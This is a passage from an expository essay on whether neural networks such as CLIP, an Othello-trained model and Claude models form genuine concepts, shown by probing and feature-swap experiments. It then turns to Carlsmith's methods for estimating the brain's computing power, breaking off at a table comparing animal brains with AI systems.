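CLIP's best-known example is its "Spider-Man" neuron, which responded to photographs of people in the costume, drawings from the comics and the written word "spider". These share no pattern of colours or edges, so the network must have learned to connect them. But the neuron also responded to real spiders and spider icons, so it is less specific than its name suggests.

CLIP was also easy to fool because it connected objects with their names. It could classify an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label on it as an iPod. Anyone with the concept of an apple knows that a label doesn't change what it is, but CLIP had learned to associate the word with the object without learning how they differ.

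### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from games of Othello, with no board or rules in the training data. Almost all the moves it produced were legal. This was still true for games with an opening that the researchers had left out of the training data, along with the quarter of all possible games that begin with it, so memorised games can't explain the result.

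To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Simple probes like the one above did badly. Probes with an extra layer did much better, with error rates as low as 1.7%, but a sceptic could still doubt that the network understands the board. Beckmann and Queloz explain the sceptic's argument by comparing the network with a climate model. The climate model may have no variable for the jet stream, although a suitable classifier could find the jet stream in the winds that the model calculates. The sceptic argues that we wouldn't say the climate model understands jet streams, so we have no more reason to say the network understands the board.

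Nanda and colleagues answered much of this doubt later in 2023 by probing for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Simple probes could then read the state of every square almost perfectly. The earlier ones had failed because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction stood for black.

Both teams then edited the network's internal record of the board. Li and colleagues flipped a disc from black to white in the activations, and Nanda and colleagues erased one. After these edits, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. The list of moves it had received was unchanged, so it must have been using its internal record to choose.

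### A board made of local rules

Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the same kind of network relies on many narrow rules. One rule updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network detect specific patterns that make a move legal. "Clock neurons" track how far the game has gone and make moves that are common at that stage more likely, such as edge moves late in the game. Nanda and colleagues also noticed that the network seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler methods are enough when few squares remain.

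Someone who understands Othello has one rule for trapping discs and applies it in every direction from every square. The network seems to have learned the consequences of that rule piece by piece. That is a good reason to deny that it understands the game as a player does, but a weaker reason to deny that it represents the board. If a clerk kept an accurate record of who owns each house in a street by following a long list of special cases, the record would still be about those houses.

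The difference would matter in a situation the list didn't cover, as detours were for the Manhattan network trained on shortest routes. Such gaps must be rare in Othello, since the network's moves are nearly always legal. But Othello has only 64 squares with three states each, its rules never change, and nothing is hidden. Local rules that are enough for Othello may not be enough for driving, where a parked car can hide a child.

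### Steps the model doesn't write down

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how features affect one another as a model answers a question. They described much of the model's activity in terms of features, then calculated how much each one contributed to later features and to the answer. The result was a diagram of the computation for a single prompt. They tested the diagram by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

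In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It correctly answered Austin. Features for Texas were active inside the model before it answered, though the prompt didn't mention Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer became Sacramento. A model that had only memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin" would not be expected to give California's capital after this change. The paper's diagram of the model's computation also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using an association as well as the two steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

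The team also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used some features specific to each language, mostly near the beginning and end of its processing. In the middle, the prompts in all three languages activated the same features for smallness and for opposites. Replacing the feature for opposites with one for synonyms changed the answer in every language. General understanding requires this kind of transfer, in which whatever the model learns about smallness from English text is available when it answers in Chinese.

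To add 36 and 59, the model used one route to estimate the answer at about 92 and others to work out its final digits. Together these gave 95. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that when the model is asked how it adds, its account has little to do with this process. People also often misreport how they reach conclusions.

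### One concept with many uses

A model's feature for Texas might only help it find capitals. To count as a concept, the feature should be usable in many thoughts, as Evans's generality constraint requires. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) came close to testing this directly in several Claude models.

They began with words that a model could say. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated how small changes in its activations, *h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>, would affect the activations in the final layer, *h*<sub>final</sub>, both at that point in the text and later. They then averaged the results over a thousand texts:

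*J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>.

Combining *J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> with the model's rule for turning final activations into words gives a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. If the activations lie far along the direction for "spider", the model is ready to mention spiders, even if it never does. The averaging removes effects that are specific to one text.

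The researchers then took several prompts about France, such as "the capital of France is", and swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China". The same swap made the model give China's capital, language and continent. The parts of the network that handle these questions all seem to use the same representation of the country.

However, the swap produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and badly for number words, mostly because the directions for number words were hardly active. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the method may have picked out the wrong directions for them. Either way, the evidence for widely shared concepts is good for some concepts and poor for others.

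Swaps also worked on steps the model never wrote down. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered 8, but swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. To check whether the direction for "spider" simply contained some trace of "8", the researchers compared swapping the animal with swapping the answer. Swapping the animal took effect in earlier layers, as expected if the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number of legs.

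The most revealing experiment on the distinction between discrimination and concepts used passages in Spanish. After researchers swapped the model's representation of "Spanish" for that of "French", the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. So the model could respond correctly to Spanish without using the representation it needed to answer questions about it. The same network seems to have both the ability to discriminate, which Brandom grants to the parrot, and the ability to use concepts, which he reserves for the speaker.

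When the researchers suppressed the ten most active of these word directions at each point in the text, the model could still write fluently, recognise the mood of a review and answer multiple-choice questions. But with the strongest version of this suppression, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

The paper's title refers to a neuroscientific theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but list differences between Claude and the brain, including that Claude has no body and largely lacks the loops of activity that sustain a thought. Anthropic's researchers studied their own company's models, but Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, has repeated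 some of the results on a publicly available model.

The method also has a limit that matters for Evans's test. It might show that "Jerry", "loves" and "Paul" are all active, but not who loves whom. Gurnee and colleagues accept that it may not capture how the model combines concepts.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers by what a network connects. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing, such as a bridge's name, description and photograph. The evidence for it is a feature that responds to all of these and little else, and that affects the network's output. In a language model, this feature should also activate other features that help define the thing, as the "cat" feature activates the "mammal" feature.

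State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts. A network can store the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco as weights through which the feature for the bridge activates the feature for the city. It can also keep a record of a changing situation, as the Othello network does. To establish this, researchers need to find the record, show that it updates as the situation changes, and show that altering it changes the network's behaviour to match.

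Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. The evidence for it is a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a general procedure and gives correct answers to cases that weren't in its training data. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a tiny network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because the ordinary sum, 126, is 13 more than 113.

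At first the network memorised its training examples, answering them perfectly and new ones badly. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. When the researchers examined it, they found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. It turns each number *a* into the angle *A* = 360° × *a*/113, then combines two angles using a rule from school trigonometry:

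cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.

An angle of more than 360° wraps around the circle, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113. Neighbouring numbers have similar cosines, so the network repeats the calculation on circles that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. By switching off parts of the network at different stages of training, the researchers found that this method had developed gradually while the network was still getting new sums wrong, and that accuracy rose as the memorised answers faded. This shift happened only when the training penalised large weights, which discouraged the network from memorising everything.

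This is strong evidence that a network can replace a list of answers with a rule. However, a network that can only add on a clock reaches Beckmann and Queloz's highest tier, because their tiers measure how deeply a system understands something, not how far that understanding extends to other subjects.

The tiers also apply to particular mechanisms, and a large model uses many at once. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude activates "basketball" partly because of the name, but the words "plays" and "sport" also activate sports in general, including football. Another study found a circuit that correctly checks whether an argument is valid, yet the model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. Other mechanisms, which respond to how plausible the sentences are, had outweighed the correct circuit.

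Beckmann and Queloz see this mixture as the main difference from human understanding. People use shortcuts too, but they can notice a shortcut and apply a principle instead, while language models seem to have little central control of this kind. Finding a good mechanism in a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it next time. This could help to explain why GPT-4o defined a rhyme scheme, broke it and then recognised the mistake.

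### Fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues raise a more general worry in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared small networks that produce the same picture, such as a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the software bred variations of them over many generations. The researchers trained the others in the standard way to copy the finished pictures.

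The two skulls looked almost identical, but the networks behind them were organised very differently. In the bred network, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or close one of its eyes while the rest stayed intact. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation. It is fractured because the network splits what should be one thing into several unconnected pieces, and entangled because it mixes things that should be separate. They suspect that large models have the same fault, which would make it harder for those models to generalise and keep learning.

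The skull network is limited evidence about large language models. It was trained on a single picture, so nothing rewarded it for treating the mouth as a separate part. A language model's training data includes bridges and countries in millions of different contexts, which does much more to encourage separate representations of them. The successful swaps of France for China show that at least some of a language model's concepts can be changed without disturbing everything else.

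The hypothesis may still be right about other concepts. The Othello network's local rules look rather like fracture, and a concept that exists in several unconnected pieces would be hard to swap by changing one direction. This could explain some of the failures with months, animals and numbers, but so could the flaws that Gurnee and colleagues suspect in their own method.

### Whose concept is it?

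Researchers choose a feature's label, so McDermott's warning about calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND" applies here too. A feature's strongest examples may suggest a pattern that is only part of what the feature responds to. Sparse autoencoders can also split one concept among several features, and some features they find don't hold up on new data. Heap and colleagues (2025) obtained interpretable features even from transformers that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

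Interventions are the best reply to this objection. If researchers have mislabelled a feature, changing it shouldn't reliably have the effects they expect from the label. In the France experiment, the researchers predicted a different answer to each question, and an arbitrary direction would be very unlikely to produce all of those answers. But this supports the label only for the uses they tested. A feature that works as "China" in questions about capitals and languages might not work in a question about trade.

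Even a correctly labelled feature may not count as a concept on some accounts. Beckmann and Queloz adopt the standard that a feature represents something if it helps cause the network's behaviour and explains its success. For Brandom, a concept would also have to play a role in giving and accepting reasons. Researchers can partly test for that role by changing one feature and seeing which of the network's conclusions change.

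Li and colleagues' first simple probes of the Othello network looked for black and white pieces, but the network distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's. From those probes alone, they could have wrongly concluded that the network had no clear representation of the board. A failed search for "person" inside a driving system would therefore be weak support for inference A.

### A detector and a vision-language model

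Probing a pedestrian detector would almost certainly reveal a feature for pedestrians, because the detector couldn't draw its boxes unless its activations differed when a pedestrian was present. Changing that feature should make boxes appear or vanish. The detector would therefore pass both steps, but this would only confirm that it can tell pedestrians from other things.

Goh and colleagues compared the Spider-Man neuron with a unit in an older image classifier that detected people in general. That unit responded to faces in photographs but not significantly to drawings of faces. A pedestrian detector's feature may be just as limited. Researchers could learn more by testing whether it also responds to a mannequin, a figure painted on a truck, or the same woman once she has boarded a bus. Even if the feature distinguished all of these correctly, they couldn't repeat the France experiment.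 We can tell from the detector's design, without looking inside, that it only outputs boxes and has no second use for the feature.

The France experiment would work on a vision-language model that drives a car. Researchers could show the model a street with a woman at the kerb, find its feature for "pedestrian" and swap it for "mannequin". They could then ask the model whether she can be hurt, whether she might answer if someone called, and whether she is likely to cross. If the model used a single concept to answer these questions and plan the car's path, the swap should change all the answers and the path together.

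The model's answers might change while its path stayed the same. That would resemble Claude calling a passage French and continuing it in Spanish. The model could use its concept of a pedestrian in conversation, but it would be steering by something else. Researchers would have to examine that separately to find out what the model would do when a child ran into the road.

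## How the computing power of a brain is estimated

Inference B compares an AI system's running compute with an equivalent figure for a brain. Engineers can calculate the AI system's running compute from its design, but researchers have to estimate the brain's figure because a brain doesn't perform FLOP that they could count.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith tries to explain what a figure for the brain's computing power could mean and then to estimate it. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to predict when AI would match people at various tasks. He consulted more than thirty experts, most of them neuroscientists, and found no consensus.

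### Enough to match a brain

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week. A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs, so the computer has to write an equally good review but needn't produce it the way a brain does. The definition leaves out whether the computer would be conscious or would matter morally.

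He compares the idea to building a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is steel. You can estimate how many bricks it would take to replace the steel. If the answer is 100,000, then that many bricks are enough, but a cleverer design might need only 20,000. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to until you say what the comparison is for.

This is a problem even for the weaker version of inference B, which treats computing power only as a limit on what a system can do. That version requires knowing the minimum computing power that would be enough, which is hard to estimate from a brain. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks. If he is right, the minimum can't be far below a sound estimate based on the brain, but Carlsmith didn't investigate the claim.

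The figure also assumes that the computer has the right software, enough memory and fast enough access to that memory. A machine with plenty of FLOP/s could still fail if it lacked one of these.

### Adding up synapses and neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing power needed to model the brain's parts. The method relies on the idea that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out everything else in the cell.

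The most familiar signal is the spike, the electrical pulse that a neuron fires. For spikes arriving at synapses, the sum is

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The number of synapses is uncertain because they are visible only under an electron microscope and decay soon after death. Neurons fire less often than many earlier estimates assumed. Some estimates used about 100 spikes a second, which certain neurons can reach in bursts. But Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He estimated that the average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was 0.16 spikes a second.

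The last input depends on how much of a spike's effect the model must capture. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a certain amount, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. In a real neuron, the effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows at least 40 FLOP for this, and Carlsmith allows 100 to account for other complications.

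The model must also work out when each neuron fires:

10^11 neurons × 10^2 to 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The neurons take as much computing as the synapses, even though there are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, because the model may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second but needs to update a synapse only when a spike arrives, perhaps once every few seconds. Both estimates range from 10^13 to 10^17, so their total, rounded to powers of ten, has the same range.

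The same range has to cover learning, which changes the strength of synapses and sometimes adds or removes them. In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith says the range plausibly does cover learning, partly because many of these changes are slow, but he counts learning among his main uncertainties.

Brains also use signals that the sum leaves out. Chemicals called neuromodulators spread through whole regions and change the behavior of many neurons at once. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) reports that such molecules, released from different branches of the same neuron, can affect whether a mouse runs or stops. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told the magazine, "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network." This is a good objection to treating today's networks as copies of brains,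 but a weaker one to the sum, because a signal can be very important and still take little computation. Carlsmith's best guess is that the other signals add little to the total, since most are slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

### The input that matters most

The estimate spans a factor of 10,000, and most of the disagreement is about how much detail is needed to model each neuron. Suppose neuroscientists established that the brain has 3 × 10^14 synapses and that each receives 0.3 spikes a second, for a total of about 10^14 spikes per second. The estimated computing power would be 10^14 for synapses plus 10^13 for neurons at the lowest level of detail, and 10^16 for synapses plus 10^17 for neurons at the highest. Even with the number of spikes settled, the two totals would differ by a factor of a thousand.

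Suppose instead that they agreed on how much detail to include, at 10 FLOP per spike and 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, but disagreed on the number of synapses and the firing rate. The total would be between 1.1 × 10^15 and 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a factor of only ten. Better measurements of synapse numbers and firing rates would therefore help much less than knowing which details of a neuron can be left out.

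The table shows what Carlsmith estimates for different models of how a neuron fires.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10^2 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | about 10^4 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | about 10^6 | about 10^17 |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 2 × 10^10 | about 2 × 10^21 |
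| The detailed simulation which that network imitates | perhaps 10^13 | perhaps 10^24 |

Eugene Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the flow of different ions through the cell's membrane. Carlsmith uses it as the top of his range because he expects many computational neuroscientists to think that even this much detail is unnecessary. The last two rows relate to the main objection to his estimate.

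### Copying a brain in every detail

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave much higher figures in a 2008 study of whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain in software. They estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports their lowest estimate as 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of how populations of neurons behave. A network of spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s, a model that included the brain's metabolism 10^25, and a model of the random behaviour of single molecules 10^43.

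The higher levels require more computing power mainly because they include more parts and shorter time steps. Even at a single level, the estimate depends heavily on how the simulation handles time. If it updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, it performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second. If it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, it performs 10^13 to 10^15.

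Someone emulating a brain without knowing which details matter has to copy all of them, just as someone copying a page in a script she can't read has to reproduce the smudges along with the letters. The figure of 10^43 is therefore an estimate of the computing power needed to copy everything down to the molecules, and is not evidence that reading or planning a route needs that much. An informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation suggested that the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolic model, but the attendees were not a random sample.

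### Scaling up from the eye

Instead of counting parts, researchers can find a piece of the brain whose job a computer already does and scale up the computing power the computer needs. In the earliest example of this functional method that Carlsmith reviews, from 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that the retina's job was to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations a second. He scaled this up to 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain.

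The retina is a sensible place to start because its task is relatively clear. It converts light into spikes that travel along about a million fibres of the optic nerve. Besides detecting edges and motion, it adapts to changes in lighting, anticipates where a moving object will be, and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks predict the retina's output for natural images more accurately than many simpler models do, but Carlsmith estimates that a full-sized network would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

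Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds another uncertainty, because the brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Over that range, Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain, and the estimates from neural networks give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The retina also may not represent the rest of the brain well, because it is more specialised than most of it and changes less with experience.

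Carlsmith also tries the method on the visual cortex, the part of the cortex that processes signals from the eyes. He compares it with an image classifier, which is similar to the pedestrian detector. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient classifier, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the classifier would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed. But it isn't as good as a person, and Carlsmith supposes that matching people would take a hundred times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He then supposes that classifying images uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's. Dividing 10^12 by these fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

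Those are his middle assumptions, which he admits are largely made up. Other assumptions he considers give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. The weakest assumption is the 1%, because it requires judging how much of the visual cortex's work a classifier does. The cortex also helps people act on what they see and predict what will happen next, whereas a classifier only labels images. Anyone who thinks that seeing a pedestrian involves much more than drawing a box around one will choose a smaller percentage and get a larger estimate for the brain. So the functional method partly depends on the dispute about understanding that inference B was supposed to avoid.

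### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers a way to cap the estimate without knowing how neurons work. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least

*kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. With arithmetic on 8-bit numbers the figure falls to about 10^21, and with the circuits that chips now use for multiplication it falls to about 10^19.

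This method, called the limit method, is not conclusive, because the brain doesn't have to work by erasing bits as a chip does. In theory, a very complicated computation can erase hardly any bits, so a computer might need more FLOP/s to match the brain than the limit calculated from the brain's energy use. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were nevertheless confident that the brain erases many more bits than the number of FLOP a computer would need for the same tasks, because biological hardware is noisy and uses energy for many things besides computation. He finds this persuasive but doesn't regard the limit as proved.

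The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast information moves around it. Extra processing is wasted if communication is too slow to keep up, and vice versa, so one quantity gives some evidence about the other. Christiano loosely estimated that the brain's communication is comparable to or somewhat worse than that of a V100, a graphics chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. That would suggest the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

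AI Impacts, a research group, used the same kind of argument but got an estimate at least a hundred times Christiano's. It treated each spike through a synapse as one step along a link in a network, which engineers also measure in supercomputers. In eight supercomputers, it found 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such step per second. The same ratio gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith checked neither estimate. Both assume that a brain balances communication and processing much as an engineered machine does, although engineers choose that balance to suit the programs they expect to run.

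Based on all four methods, he concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He thinks it less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than 10^21. These probabilities are his subjective judgments. He also finds the reasons to go below the mechanistic range stronger than the reasons to go above it. Evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch, and many neurons may be doing much the same thing as their neighbours. A similar estimate for a computer chip, which assigns FLOPs to every small electrical event, can also be too high, because a single floating-point addition involves a great many such events.

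### Is one neuron a deep network?

The strongest reason for a higher estimate is that a single neuron may compute far more than the calculation assumes. Neurons receive most of their inputs through dendrites, which branch out from the cell body. Dendrites can combine inputs along the way to the cell body and fire small spikes of their own. The simplest models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry every input to the cell body, which adds them up.

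*Dendrites and Efficiency* describes dendrites that respond when either of two inputs is active but not when both are. A single artificial unit of the usual kind can't do this, because if each input alone is enough to activate it, both together will activate it too. These dendrites can do it because their spikes are largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger a spike, and shrink as the input gets stronger.

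David Beniaguev and colleagues measured the complexity of a neuron by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a large cell from the cortex and trained networks to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. Carlsmith reports that they needed a network with seven layers of 128 units each. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a single layer of 128 units was enough. So the extra layers were needed to imitate those receptors, whose effects depend on the voltage already present in the dendrite.

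The seven-layer network uses about ten million multiplications and ten million additions to simulate each millisecond of the neuron's activity. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 of them. If a computer had to do this much work for every neuron, Carlsmith's favoured figure of 10^15 FLOP/s would be too low by a factor of two million.

Much of that computation now appears to have been due to the kind of network they used. Three years after Carlsmith's report, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell with about 8,000 parameters instead of about ten million. The original network stored nothing between steps, so it had to process a stretch of recent inputs again at every step. The new network stores values that fade over time, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell, and groups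 nearby inputs into branches.

If each of those 8,000 parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, simulating a cell takes roughly 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s, and simulating 10^11 cells takes 1.6 × 10^18. That is more than a thousand times lower, though still above the top of the mechanistic range. It is probably too high for the whole brain, because most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each, whereas the simulated neuron had 1,278.

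The neuron is still not simple, even though the smaller model can simulate it. The model needed between ten and twenty stored values to be accurate, and it failed unless it combined inputs in a strongly nonlinear way, so that the effect of two inputs together differed from the sum of their separate effects. In 2025, Quanta Magazine still described a neuron as needing five to eight layers of artificial units. That is true of networks like the one Beniaguev's team used, but the number of layers is a poor guide to how much computation is needed.

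Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the question and now runs Anthropic, suggested a more general reason to expect dendrites to be cheap. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and deciding whether the total is enough to make it fire takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. Now divide the inputs among ten branches, each of which adds up 100 of them and applies its own nonlinear step before passing on the result. The total is

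10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP.

The second neuron can do more interesting things with about a tenth more computation. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so even the most elaborate version needs only about 11 times as much computation as the simple one. But this assumes that the simple model adds up every input at every step, whereas the mechanistic estimate counts computation only for inputs that have received a spike. Carlsmith acknowledges that updating hundreds of branches every millisecond could raise that lower estimate a hundredfold or more.

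It is also unclear how closely a model must match the neuron. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, simulated a neuron from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, as it would behave in an animal running around a track. A simple two-layer model explained 96% of the variation in the neuron's voltage, about as much as a deep network did. But both missed the brief bumps in voltage caused by spikes in the dendrites. These bumps are small, but they strongly affect exactly when the neuron fires.

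Kim and colleagues warn that a measure of spike prediction like the one Beniaguev's team used couldn't show whether a model had included the dendritic spikes, because the score depended mostly on the many moments when the neuron was silent. Spieler and colleagues judged their small model by a similar measure, so it may also be missing something. Whether that matters depends on whether the brain uses the exact timing of spikes or mainly their rate. Neuroscientists still disagree about this, and the answer seems to differ between parts of the brain.

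Knowing exactly how much computation it takes to predict a neuron's behaviour wouldn't settle how much useful computation the neuron does. Predicting a hurricane can take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane could do the supercomputer's other work. Beniaguev's team proposed testing this by training a real neuron on a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimates, but Christiano told Carlsmith that he very much doubted it would succeed.

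A biologically complicated neuron can carry out a simple calculation. Locusts have a neuron that responds to objects on a collision course, and researchers think the electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body computes logarithms, multiplies and adds. A program could do the same with a handful of operations, without simulating the cell's membrane. For most neurons in the cortex, though, nobody knows what the calculation is, so modellers have to imitate the cell instead.

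### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Neuroscientists could learn which details matter by building a whole nervous system in software, then gradually simplifying it and seeing when it stops working. The obvious candidate is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers published its connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, in 1986. Yet as of 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to build one, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

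Lack of computing power can't be the reason, because 302 neurons at 10^6 FLOP/s each, the top of the mechanistic range, need about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, far less than a laptop provides. A map of connections doesn't show how strong each connection is, how each cell responds to its inputs, or how either changes with experience. Without that information, researchers can have more than enough computing power to simulate the worm and still not know what to compute.

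Simple models have done better with fruit flies. In 2024 neuroscientists completed a connectome, or map of neural connections, for an entire adult fly brain, which has well over 100,000 neurons. Simulations that combine such a map with very simple spiking neurons have correctly predicted which cells respond to sugar and help start feeding. For that purpose, the pattern of connections seems to matter more than the fine detail of each cell. But identifying the cells in a feeding circuit is a much smaller task than reproducing how a fly learns, courts and navigates, and models with such simple neurons may fail to do that.

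Artificial networks offer another way to test how much detail is useful. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) compared networks with the same number of parameters, ranging from many simple units to a few complicated ones. On two tasks, adding spoken digits and predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, the best networks had units of intermediate complexity. Quadrupling the number of parameters for the text task changed the best design from 512 units with 15 stored values each to 1,024 units with 25. The researchers found a similar optimum when they fixed the number of FLOP instead.

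This suggests that the complexity of real neurons may be useful and not just an accident of biology. It doesn't show that brains need a larger budget, because the complicated units performed better with the same one. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who studies neural circuits at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that the practical aim is to find a "sweet spot" of useful detail, since every addition takes computing power.

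The old range is still in use. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) expresses the world's computing power as a number of human brains, using 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, with limits of 10^15 and 10^17. Sharma calls this a rough yardstick and bases it on earlier reviews, so his use of the range isn't new evidence that it is right.

An error in the estimated FLOP/s per neuron would affect comparisons between a chip and a brain more than comparisons between two brains. If every neuron needs a thousand times more FLOP/s than estimated, the figures for a honeybee and a person both rise a thousandfold, and the ratio between them stays the same. The chip's FLOP/s would not change, so a chip that seemed to match a person could turn out to match only a much smaller animal.

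## Where AI systems fall on a scale of animal brains, and what has been inferred about moral status

Comparing an AI system's computing power with that of an insect or a mouse requires choosing what to measure. The table below compares three animals with three machines on three measures. GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. Mistral Large 4 is a language model from the French company Mistral, which released its parameters in October 2026 for anyone to download. The third machine is the computer that Tesla began putting in its cars in 2019 to run its driving software.

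| | Synapses or parameters | Running compute (FLOP/s) | Total over a lifetime or in training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^10 | 4 × 10^16 |
| Mouse | 7 × 10^10 to 7 × 10^11 | 10^12 | 6 × 10^19 |
| Human | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^24 |
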